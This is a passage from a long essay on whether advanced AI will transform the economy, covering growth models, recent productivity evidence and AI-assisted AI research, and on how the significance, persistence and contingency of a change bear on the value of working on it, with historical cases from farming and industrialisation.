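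The 30% threshold for explosive growth can therefore be a misleading test of whether the world will be different in kind. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a ten-thousandfold rise in world output over 80 years would not count as explosive, because it averages about 12% a year. Such a rise would still make the world unrecognisable.

Land, energy and physical capital might also run short, as labour might, but Erdil and Besiroglu judged it unlikely that any of them would stop growth from reaching 30% a year. Built-up land covers only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the planet carries about a thousand times the energy people use. Capital is more likely to limit growth, because factories take time to build. China sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at around 15%, so the world would have to double the fastest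 rate on record.

### How slowly the bottlenecks might clear

Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and first ask how much growth automation has produced so far. They estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. So most of the gain comes from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their subsequent growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined).

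Jones and Tonetti then project future growth in two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes go to infinity, but not until around 2060. In both cases automation produces ideas that allow more automation, but growth cannot explode until the last weak links are gone.

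These results are fragile. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT's research tool for the history of which tasks people automated and when, a step they call "heroic". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes very different figures from the same paper, with output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. The version that puts the explosion around 2060 is dated less than three weeks after he wrote.

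The biggest assumption is the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to a talk by Jones, finds much of the reasoning sensible but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger attributes the difference to automation happening earlier than Jones is "willing to imagine". People who agree completely about weak links can still make forecasts this different, because the theory doesn't predict when machines will learn to do the remaining tasks. That depends on the abilities of future AI systems, which the forecasters in the previous section disagreed about.

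People still cite a lower estimate from 2024, in which Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. Both estimates cover a single decade, and neither is much evidence about an economy in which machines do nearly everything. People who cite them against transformative AI are in effect assuming that it won't arrive.

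### Steam, electricity and "normal technology"

Economic history gives another reason to expect continuity. Nicholas Crafts found in 2004 that steam power contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect after 1850, around a hundred years after James Watt improved the engine. Engines first had to get better and cheaper, and people had to build the railways, ships and factories that used them. Factory owners were also slow to benefit from electricity, because the big gains came only after they rearranged their buildings around small electric motors.

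Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They would also call electricity normal, so the word doesn't mean trivial. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. On this view, startling new models can appear every few months while their effects on the economy take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

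*AI is much more evolutionary than revolutionary* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, makes the stronger claim that past inventions, the digital industry and AI research itself all show "Evolution, not revolution", and that AI therefore does not warrant stringent regulation. But a long record of gradual change is weak evidence about a machine that replaces human labour in general, because there has never been one. Gradual change can also call for strict rules, as industrial pollution did.

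Erdil and Besiroglu accept that history should make us doubt any claim that a new technology will speed up growth. Computers, cars and aeroplanes did not noticeably raise the growth rate. They would not expect cheap fusion power to raise it much either. But these technologies all left labour as the one major input that investment could not increase. If AI can replace workers in all kinds of work, it removes the constraint that kept growth within the usual 2% after earlier inventions.

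AI might also avoid some of the delays that held back steam and electricity. A factory owner had to redesign the factory to use electric motors well, but a machine that could do whatever an employee does could take over the job as it stands, using the same software. It could also help with any reorganisation that was still needed. This argument applies only to very capable machines, because an AI system that does two-thirds of a job needs someone to redesign the job around it. Narayanan and Kapoor's history is therefore a good guide to the years before full automation. It also remains a decent guide to how quickly institutions adopt technology, since a hospital might take years to trust a machine surgeon even if it were better than the human ones from the first day.

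### Signs of either pattern by 2026

If weak links matter, they should show up first in software, where AI has gone furthest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before AI use was so widespread.

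Developers who used the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. But they made only 2.8 times as many "commits", the sets of changes that programmers record as they work. They worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, so the increase in released software was far smaller than the increase in code.

This fits the weak-link theory well. Someone still has to review the code, decide whether it belongs in the product and prepare the release. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ between AI's output and the human effort that follows it at 0.25, lower than either of the middling values in the table above. At that value, if people kept a tenth of the work, unlimited automation could multiply output by at most about 22.

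The evidence from consumers is less encouraging. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four major app marketplaces and found more new apps, but total usage during the apps' first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The data don't show whether the additional apps aren't much good or people need longer to find them.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry, and it measures quality only indirectly. The effect has also grown with each generation of tools. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, compared with 30% for all the tools together. Demirer and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers down by 19%. Later systems may take over the reviewing too, which would move the bottleneck elsewhere or remove it.

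AI doesn't yet appear able to replace experience. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research by Daniotti and colleagues, who estimated that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive, presumably because knowing which suggestions to reject helped more than having many of them.

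AI has had little visible effect on the wider economy so far. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Slow growth today does little to show which of the two views is right, because we would expect it both early in the life of a general-purpose technology and shortly before a growth explosion caused by automating the last weak links. Even in the explosive case, growth stays ordinary until late in the process.

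### Whether AI research is feeding itself

AI research is the more informative place to look, because a feedback loop there could bring the remaining tasks within reach sooner. People often call this loop recursive self-improvement, but some use the term for any help that AI gives to AI research and others only for research that runs without people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) replace the term with the more precise question of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

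They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their rough calibration goes as follows:

1. Research effort has been tripling every year, and so has algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers need a third as much computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. So tripling the effort triples the efficiency.
2. On past trends, tripling the efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
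3. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points have to triple research effort in turn. That requires each point to add about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a point adds in practice from a survey of Anthropic staff, who reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The best Claude models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. Quadrupling over 16 points comes to about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A broader survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even the higher figure implies only about 4% a point.

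The gap between 9% and 15% is less reassuring than it looks, though. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort is still tripling, the threshold drops to about 7%, and Anthropic's self-reported gain would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising, as it has so far. On the other hand, research effort may now be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the extra effort isn't producing a matching increase in progress, the threshold is higher than 15%.

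Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill work at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. In a research note on its website, *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), they write that an acceleration might fizzle out for several reasons, but that the evidence for none of them is overwhelming. They call their calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

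Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could get much better at improving AI without getting much better at anything else. A computer can check in minutes whether a program runs faster, and it can learn from thousands of such checks, but nobody can check a school reform or a marketing plan that way. They think that in the near term, faster progress on tasks that can be checked quickly is more likely than a general acceleration. This could produce breakthroughs in mathematics and the search for new materials while messier parts of life changed little. Progress might also spread to other tasks, for instance if AI systems discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

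### From what machines can do to what people let them do

Even full automation would depend on people's choices. Cunningham and colleagues call a task automatable when AI can do it as well as people and at the same cost, but they note that people may still do it because of regulation or slow adoption. The growth models mostly skip this stage by assuming that firms use whichever is cheaper, AI or people.

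Some customers will want a human even when a machine is cheaper. People pay to watch human chess champions even though software plays better, and many would probably prefer a human therapist or teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that between 5% and 10% of today's tasks have value only when a person does them. With their preferred elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7, output could still rise more than a thousandfold. To prevent a transformation, these tastes would have to be much stronger and goods much harder to substitute.

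Governments could do more to slow growth down. Erdil and Besiroglu thought in 2023 that regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that held back would give up enormous wealth and military power. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial methods to itself by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. Smugglers got both out from the 1780s onwards, and the government gave up in the 1840s. But England was trying to stop other countries from using machines that they wanted. A public that doesn't want the machines is in a stronger position, at least within its own borders. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

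AI could also change the world for the worse long before it does most of the economy's work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because production requires every link to hold, while breaking one can be enough to do great damage. For example, an AI system that was superhuman only at software could help somebody attack the financial system.

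If machines do nearly all the work, the world will almost certainly be different in kind, whichever growth model is right. Most adults now spend much of their lives working and rely on wages, their own or a relative's, to live. That arrangement would end even if output never grew by more than 3% a year. But knowing that such machines are possible isn't enough to predict whether this would happen in 2040 or 2140, whether societies would allow it at all, or who would own the machines. Ownership could determine whether everyone can live without working or most people depend on the goodwill of a few owners.

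## Why the size of a change does not measure the value of working on it

Even if AI does make the world different in kind, Garfinkel's objection still applies, because he argued that the importance of a change does not by itself give anyone leverage over it. A simple formula shows how working on a huge change can have little value, and also when the size of a change should determine whether it gets priority.

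### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, start with a state of affairs, such as the use of a technology or the survival of an institution. They ask how much of its value comes from a particular action, and multiply three factors to find out:

- Significance is how much value the state adds per unit of time.
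- Persistence is how long the state lasts if somebody takes the action.
- Contingency is the share of that time that is due to the action. It is 1 if the state would never have existed otherwise, and 0 if it would have lasted just as long anyway.

Let *T* be the time the state lasts given the action, Δ*T* the part of that time due to the action, and Δ*V* the value the action adds. Then:

Δ*V* = (Δ*V*/Δ*T*) × *T* × (Δ*T*/*T*)

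The terms on the right are, in order, significance, persistence and contingency. The equation is true by definition, because everything except Δ*V* cancels. It therefore helps only if the three terms are easier to estimate than Δ*V* itself.

MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a state that would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. Without some action, the state would exist only in the second and third periods, but the action would make it exist in all four. Persistence is 4, contingency is 1/2, and significance is 4.5, the average value over the two added periods. Their product is 9, the sum of the values in those two periods (1 and 8). The value in the two middle periods doesn't count, however large it is, because the state would have existed then anyway.

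The definitions make most sense when an action mainly changes how long a state lasts. But an action can also improve a state without prolonging it. If safer boilers don't make steam power last longer, for example, Δ*T* is zero and the formula breaks down. One solution is to treat the use of safer boilers as a separate state with its own duration. MacAskill and colleagues also sketch an alternative that defines contingency as the share of a state's value, rather than its duration, that is due to the action. They don't claim that either version suits every decision. Both versions cover one state at a time, so judging an action as a whole requires adding up its effects on every state, including harmful effects.

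When the outcome is uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues assume that the best action is the one with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They then use expected durations in their formula. Estimating the average of each factor separately and multiplying the results would be a mistake. Suppose a law is equally likely to last 10,000 years whatever you do, or to last 100 years but only if you campaign for it. Its average persistence is 5,050 years and its average contingency is 0.5, and multiplying them gives 2,525 years as the effect of your campaign. But the campaign adds 100 years in one case and nothing in the other, so it adds 50 years on average. This mistake is easy to make about AI, because the features of a technology that last longest may be the ones that nobody could have changed.

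### A large change that would have come anyway

In the following example, also with invented numbers, technology A adds 1,000 units of value a year for 10,000 years. It would have come anyway, but an early worker brings it forward by two years. Choice B is between two technical standards. The better one adds only 10 units a year, also for 10,000 years, and an early worker accounts for 5% of that.

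| | Significance (units a year) | Persistence (years) | Contingency | Value of the early worker's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 2,000 |
| Choice B | 10 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 5,000 |

Technology A is a hundred times larger, but it is worth less than half as much to work on.

The 5% could come from a higher chance that people adopt the better standard, rather than from the standard lasting 500 years longer. Perhaps the standard would last 20,000 years if people adopted it, and the worker raises the chance of adoption from 47.5% to 50%. Its expected duration then rises from 9,500 years to 10,000, and the extra 500 are due to her.

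Technology A becomes the better choice once its contingency exceeds 0.0005, which in this example means bringing it forward by more than five years. Size therefore does matter, as long as inevitability doesn't cancel it out. The result also depends on the assumption that the worker on choice B accounts for 5%. If she accounted for only 1%, her contribution would be worth 1,000 units, half as much as the work on A. The example shows that ranking causes by size can go wrong, but it can't show that this happens for AI.

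A longer future need not favour work on the larger change. If both states lasted 20,000 years, the contingency of A would halve, and its two extra years would still be worth 2,000 units. The work on B would be worth 10,000 units if the worker still accounted for 5%.

The philosopher Toby Ord derives a general version of this result in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Let *v*₀ be the value of humanity's existence per year today, *v*ₑ its value per year at the end, and *t* the time by which somebody brings all progress forward. If the end date is fixed, perhaps by the death of the sun, the gain is about (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *t*. The length of the future does not appear in this formula because humanity in effect swaps a short period at today's level for an equally short one at the final level.

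Faster progress may also bring humanity's end sooner, for example by leading to an invention that kills everyone. On the simplest model, humanity only loses a short period at today's level, so the change is worth −*v*₀ × *t*. Ord notes that faster progress could still be good in this case if it meant spending less time exposed to other dangers, or if safety advanced faster than the dangers did, but speed alone doesn't provide either benefit.

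Two years is also a generous assumption. Ord suggests that bringing all progress forward by one year might take about a year's effort from everyone alive, and that even an unusually good opportunity would probably gain days. Speeding up a single technology should be easier, but if the early worker on A gained only two days, her contribution would be worth between 5 and 6 units.

Ord has a similar doubt about permanent improvements, and choice B is supposed to be one. Someone who makes a scientific discovery usually just makes it sooner than somebody else would have, so an improvement counts as permanent only if it would not have happened eventually anyway. Preventing extinction meets this condition more easily than most things, because nobody could reverse extinction later.

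### The technology, its better forms and one more worker

Now suppose that choice B is a choice about how to build technology A, which adds 1,010 units a year in its better form and 1,000 in its worse one. There are three quantities to keep apart:

- The total effect of the technology, compared with a world that never has it, is about ten million units.
- The difference between its better and worse forms is 100,000 units.
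- One more worker changes the outcome by 5,000 units.

The value of one more person working on AI depends on how much the possible forms of the technology differ and how much that person can affect which form people choose. The argument from size leaves out both factors, because it is based only on the technology's total effect.

The difference between the forms can also be larger than the total effect. If the worse form of A did 1,000 units of harm a year, the two forms would differ by about 20 million units. People who worry that AI could cause extinction are concerned with this difference, and they could make their case even if the better form of AI changed very little.

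The three factors that effective altruists usually use to compare causes are meant to measure the effect of one more worker. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines them so that their product is the good done by each extra person or dollar:

- Scale, or importance, is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
- Solvability, or tractability, is the percentage of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
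- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from one extra person or dollar.

For example, suppose that solving 1% of a problem is worth 1,000 units and that doubling the effort would solve 10% of it, or 0.1% for each percent of extra effort. If 50 people already work on the problem, one more person increases the effort by 2%, so she adds 1,000 × 0.1 × 2 = 200 units. If 5,000 people already work on it, she adds 2 units.

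Scale is the value of solving a problem, not the total effect of a technology. In the example of technology A, the problem is that people may choose the worse form, and solving it is worth 100,000 units. Using the technology's total effect of ten million units as the scale would overstate the value of the work a hundredfold.

Even a correct figure for scale is only one factor in the value of working on a problem. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which is responsible in some way for almost two thirds of ill health worldwide. Very few research institutes focus on preventing its causes, but one reason is that many scientists think ageing would be very hard to prevent.

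MacAskill and colleagues connect the two frameworks by separating work from progress:

value of extra work = (value of extra progress) × (progress from extra work)

A problem's importance is the value of making extra progress on it. Significance, persistence and contingency help to estimate that value, one state of affairs at a time. Tractability and neglectedness together determine how much progress extra work makes. In the table above, the action was one person's work, so the contingencies already reflect how hard the problem is and how many others are working on it. Multiplying by tractability and neglectedness as well would count those factors twice.

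The usual reason to favour neglected problems is that people do the easiest useful work first, so later workers achieve less. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. MacAskill and colleagues explain that if progress is proportional to effort, the thousandth worker adds as much as the tenth, so it doesn't matter how crowded the field is. They suggest asking how much easier progress is for the next worker than on average over the whole problem, a ratio they call "leverage". Garfinkel uses the word more broadly.

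For some problems, partial progress may be worth nothing. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* contrasts laying a railway with giving cash to people in extreme poverty, where each percent of progress is worth about as much as the last. Another mile of track has no value if you know that the money will run out before the line is finished. If making AI safe is more like laying a railway, the value of one more worker depends heavily on whether everyone else will do enough to finish the job.

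### Whether large changes contain large choices

A defender of the argument from size can accept these distinctions and still treat size as evidence of leverage. A technology that changes every part of life involves many decisions, each affecting more people for longer. If the better form of a technology is typically 1% better than the worse one, the gap between the two forms is a hundred times larger for a technology with a hundred times the effect.

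Ord's mathematics supports part of this. An action that raises the value of the whole future by a fixed percentage is worth more the better and longer that future is. For example, raising the probability that humanity survives near-term dangers from 80% to 81% raises the expected value of the future by 1.25%. If work on AI has proportional effects like this, its value depends on how much is at stake, but if it only brings a benefit forward, its value doesn't depend on how long people will enjoy that benefit.

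Scale may also vary more than tractability does. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* considers a cause 300 times larger than another, and argues that saying it might be 100 times less tractable is a much stronger claim than it sounds. A common assumption is that every doubling of effort solves the same share of a problem. If that share is 10% for the smaller cause, it is 0.1% for a cause 100 times less tractable. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original effort, would then solve just 1% of the larger cause. Few problems that people seriously consider working on are that intractable.

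This is a good reason not to dismiss a large problem just because it looks difficult. But the essay makes an exception for causes with no feasible plan, and Garfinkel thought the Englishman of 1780 was in roughly that position. The comparison also assumes that Amy has measured the scale of a problem. If her factor of 300 compares the total effects of two technologies, she doesn't yet know which problem is larger.

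Contingency may also be lower for larger changes. A technology with enormous benefits gives many people a motive to develop it, so if one inventor gives up, another will probably take her place. Important choices about the technology also attract governments, companies and campaigners. If a choice a hundred times larger attracts a hundred times as many people, and the usual diminishing returns apply, one more person adds about as much value as she would by working on the smaller choice.

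An outcome can be uncertain even when nobody can still influence it. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* illustrates this with two cases in which you campaign for a city council bill. In the first, the members are undecided and will respond to argument. In the second, you suspect that the mayor has already decided and that most of the council will follow, but you don't know what the mayor has decided. You might put the odds of the bill passing at 50% in both cases, but your campaign has much better prospects in the first. Similarly, someone might give even odds that AI will go well because people can still influence the outcome, or because it is already settled and they don't know which way.

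Charity Entrepreneurship's *Why we look at the limiting factor instead of the problem scale* offers some practical evidence against relying on size. The organisation, which helps people start charities, looked at what was stopping several existing ones from doing more. None had run out of people to help. The Against Malaria Foundation, for example, was short of funding and had logistical bottlenecks, but plenty of people still had malaria. If a shortage of surgeons will stop a surgical charity before it reaches 20 million patients, it will help the same number of people whether 20 million or 200 million need the operation.

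This argument is weaker for AI than for surgery. An operation is worth the same however many patients are waiting, whereas a given reduction in the risk of a catastrophe is worth more when the stakes are higher. A shortage of experienced researchers might limit how much anyone can reduce the risk, but the value of any reduction would still depend on the stakes.

In the comments on the article, one reader defends size as a guide to where to look, because if a problem is large and few people are working on it, there is a fair chance that they have overlooked an easy way to help. But the reader adds that once you have some idea how cost-effective the available options are, knowing the problem's size and neglectedness adds little. That seems about right for AI, where size is a useful first clue but should matter much less once there are specific projects to compare.

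### Acting on small chances

Someone might argue that even if one person has little chance of affecting how AI turns out, the stakes are high enough to make that chance worth taking. 80,000 Hours scores problems this way, counting a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to solving a tenth of it for certain. It acknowledges that people who dislike risk may not value the two equally, but considers treating them as equal a good approximation.

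In the invented example, we can read the break-even contingency of 0.0005 as a probability. If a worker had one chance in 2,000 of deciding whether technology A ever existed, her expected contribution would be 5,000 units, the same as from working on choice B. So if you accept expected value as the standard, high stakes can justify acting on small chances.

Ord gives a more realistic case, comparing faster progress with better odds of survival. Suppose humanity would last a million years if it survived near-term dangers, and would spend most of that time at a high level. Bringing all progress forward by a year would then be worth roughly as much as improving the odds of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much more achievable.

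The value of working on AI depends on the chance that the work will change the outcome. A 10% probability that AI will transform the world by some date is not a 10% chance that a particular researcher will affect how it does so. Multiplying the stakes by the probability of transformation would make almost any job connected with AI look enormously valuable. The calculation also has to include the chance of making things worse. If a project has one chance in 1,000 of helping and the same chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is zero, however high the stakes are.

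These chances are also very hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours scores each problem on scale, solvability and neglectedness, and a two-point difference on any of them represents a factor of ten. If you overestimate all three by two points each, you overestimate the value of the work a thousandfold. That error is enough to reverse a comparison between two causes even if one is a hundred times larger. 80,000 Hours advises against putting weight on the absolute figures and prefers to use the scores for comparisons.

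Someone working on nuclear war or engineered pandemics could also argue that their work has a small chance of preventing enormous losses. To put AI above those problems, you would need evidence that its stakes are higher or that an extra person has a better chance of affecting the outcome there.

### Studying a change before anyone knows how to steer it

The argument from size is stronger as a case for research, because you can study whether a change can be steered without already knowing that it can. Garfinkel said in his talk that too little work had gone into analysing the case for giving AI priority. He thought such analysis might be especially valuable because it could shape how effective altruists divided their efforts for years.

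In the invented example, suppose someone gives up work on choice B, worth 5,000 units, to study technology A. She has a one-in-ten chance of finding a way for a later worker to achieve a contingency of 0.01, which would be worth 100,000 units. The later worker would otherwise have added 5,000 units through choice B, so the discovery would be worth 95,000. A one-in-ten chance of it is worth 9,500, almost twice the 5,000 she gives up, so the study is worth doing even though she will probably find nothing.

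This result depends on the size of the technology. If A added only 10 units a year, the same discovery would let the later worker add only 1,000 units. She would do better to ignore the discovery and work on choice B, so the study would have no value. A large change can therefore be worth investigating when a small one that is equally hard to influence is not.

80,000 Hours says that problems nobody has worked on may turn out to be easier than people think. Early researchers can also make it easier for others to contribute. In the comments on Charity Entrepreneurship's article, a reader who works on wild animal welfare observes that hardly anyone could do research on aligning AI with human aims until a few years earlier, and asks whether that means nobody should have started. The author replies that successful fields are a biased sample, because people forget the ones that never took off.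 A field's success doesn't show that starting it was a good decision, just as winning the lottery doesn't show that buying the ticket was.

The case for study is also much narrower than the original conclusion. It supports paying some people to find out whether and how the effects of AI can be steered, but adding more researchers becomes less valuable as the easier questions are answered. It doesn't justify a particular safety project or show that a biologist should change fields.

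Research of this kind is useful only if its results could change what somebody does. Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons keep changing. He thought this had happened to him to some extent, since he had first worried mainly about catastrophic accidents and later more about political instability. He said the change may have been sensible but was also something of a warning sign.

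## What earlier technologies changed for good, and whether anyone could have steered them

Garfinkel's doubt about leverage comes from history, and mainly from farming and industry. Both changed the world permanently, but "permanent" can mean two things.

A change is irreversible if nobody undoes it. The world won't go back to foraging, because foraging could feed only a tiny fraction of the people now alive. A lasting outcome is path-dependent if different events earlier on would have led to a different outcome. People in Mexico would almost certainly be farming today whatever had happened in 1519, but most of them speak Spanish because Hernán Cortés's side won a war.

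People can make a large difference only to outcomes that depend on earlier choices or events, because working to bring about a change that would have come anyway achieves little. The shifts to farming and industry are clearly irreversible, short of a catastrophe. It is much less clear how many of their effects could have been different, or whether anyone at the time could have known which effects to aim for.

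### Farming began many times

Archaeologists think that people started farming independently in at least half a dozen regions, including the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. Farmers in Mexico can't have got the idea from the Middle East, because their ancestors had lost touch with Eurasia thousands of years earlier. Farming began in all of these regions within the last 12,000 years or so, although our species is over 200,000 years old.

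Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger proposed in 2001 that farming was close to impossible during the last ice age because the climate was cold, dry and erratic, and the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. When the climate became warm and steady, they argued, farming could work in many places. Groups that farmed then outnumbered and displaced groups that didn't, which made farming close to compulsory in the long run. If this is right, a band of foragers that refused to plant anything would only have delayed farming in its own valley. Garfinkel, in his interview with Lempel and colleagues, called someone living in 10,000 BC "an even more extreme case" than someone living at the start of industry.

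Much of what followed farming also arose independently in separate places. The Spanish soldiers who reached Mexico found cities, kings, priests, taxes and slaves in a society that had developed apart from their own since the ice age. Geography explains some of the differences between societies. Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali have argued that strong hierarchies grew up around cereals because grain ripens all at once and keeps for months, so a ruler's men can easily collect it. Cassava is hard to tax because it can stay in the ground until its owner wants to eat it. On this account, differences that nobody chose have lasted for thousands of years.

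Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a forum essay, estimates that farming's harmful phase lasted about 10,000 years and industry's closer to 100. These figures are very rough, and the essay's wider survey of technologies relies partly on ChatGPT's answers. Even if the harm was as bad as the essay claims, perhaps nobody had a realistic chance to prevent it.

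### Industry and the Englishman of 1780

The effects of industry are easier to measure. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* gives estimates of worldwide output per person in 1990 dollars, adjusted for prices. Output per person stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy was probably between 25 and 30 years for most of recorded history. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak.

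Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed nearly 10% of the world's population and that Genghis Khan's conquests killed almost as many, but the population recovered both times. The Second World War is a small kink in a rising line on his population chart.

This is good evidence that terrible events can leave little mark on world totals, but weaker evidence that they had no other lasting effects. Muehlhauser's measures track how long people live and how much they produce, and would barely register a change in their language or religion. He found no long-run data on happiness or social life. He also assumed that industry caused the rise in his measures, though he admitted that this was quite plausibly wrong and hard to prove.

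Farming began many times, but industry began once, in Britain, and spread by imitation, which makes it harder to tell whether industry was bound to happen. Muehlhauser notes that Heron built a working steam engine in the ancient world without setting off an industrial revolution, presumably because other necessary conditions were missing. It is easier to show that individual inventors were replaceable. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, often within a few years of each other. Without James Watt, somebody else would probably have improved the steam engine before long.

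Garfinkel imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wanted to make a difference that would still matter in 2000. When Lempel asked what the man might have tried, Garfinkel offered three suggestions but said he hadn't thought much about the scenario.

The Englishman could have tried to influence which country led. Britain dominated much of the world because it industrialised first, and he might have thought that another country would use the position better. Garfinkel doubted that this would have had a lasting effect, because Britain's lead had already faded a good deal after 200 years. He also suspected that existing institutions largely determined who would lead, so even a large organisation might have made little difference.

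Garfinkel's point about the fading lead is less convincing than his point about institutions. Britain lost its dominance, but English is still the main language of science and aviation, and borders drawn by European governments still divide much of Africa. If France had industrialised first, some of this would probably be different. But someone in Britain in 1780 could hardly have predicted which effects would last, let alone whether the effects of French dominance would be better.

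He could also have helped new techniques spread faster or tried to raise economic growth in general. These projects are more realistic for one person, but Ord's calculations suggest they would probably have added little over the long run.

Even an expert could have struggled to foresee the effects of new machinery. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* describes how David Ricardo, one of the leading economists of his day, told Parliament in 1819 that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". Spinning machines seemed to support his view, because many of the home spinners they displaced found work weaving the cheap new yarn. But the power looms that followed created few new jobs, and each could outproduce 10 to 20 handloom weavers. Average pay for handloom weavers in the English cotton industry fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 by 1820. In 1821, Ricardo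 added a chapter to his main book accepting that machinery could make workers worse off.

Ricardo made this mistake about his own country while the change was under way. The Englishman of 1780 would have had to predict much further ahead. One of industry's most lasting effects may be the warming from burning coal and oil, and Svante Arrhenius didn't estimate how much carbon dioxide warms the planet until 1896.

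Reformers did improve life for people living through industrialization. Knowable Magazine describes how England gave its industrial cities seats in Parliament in 1832, sent inspectors into factories under an 1833 act, and made food cheaper in the 1840s by repealing tariffs on grain. These reforms mattered enormously to the people they helped. But other industrial countries later passed factory laws too, so an English reformer may mostly have brought forward reforms that would have come eventually.

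### The plough and the slave trades

Economists have tried to measure how long the effects of historical events last. In a typical "persistence study", they compare places that had different experiences centuries ago and look for a corresponding difference today.

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested an idea that the economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970. Ploughing takes a strong grip and bursts of upper-body strength, and the animals are dangerous to small children, whereas a farmer can use a hoe while minding a child and stop at any moment. So where people used ploughs, men did most of the fieldwork and women worked at home. Boserup thought that people came to see this division as natural, and continued to see it that way after the farming that produced it had ended.

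Alesina and colleagues used records of pre-industrial societies and data on where the world's language groups live to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors used the plough. They then compared 165 countries, adjusting for present income and for features of the older societies, such as climate and political development. In 2000, the share of women in the labour force was about 12 percentage points lower where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than where nobody's had. The average across countries was 51%. Women in countries with more plough ancestry also owned fewer businesses and held fewer seats in parliament.

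Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues compared crops. Ploughing helps much more with wheat, barley and rye than with sorghum and millet, which are otherwise similar, with about the same yields and uses. Where soil and climate suited the first group rather than the second, people were more likely to have ploughed, and men and women are less equal today. Estimates based only on this variation in soil and climate agreed with the study's other estimates.

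Alesina and colleagues also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who grew up under the same laws and in the same job markets whatever their ancestry. Women whose families came from plough cultures were still less likely to have jobs, which suggests that parents had passed on beliefs about men's and women's roles.

If the findings hold, a difference in farming tools has affected family life for many centuries, and long after most of the people concerned stopped farming. The comparison of crops makes the causal claim more convincing because soil and climate influenced who used the plough. But to the extent that they did, the differences were never up to anyone, which makes the case less relevant to whether people can steer a technology's lasting effects.

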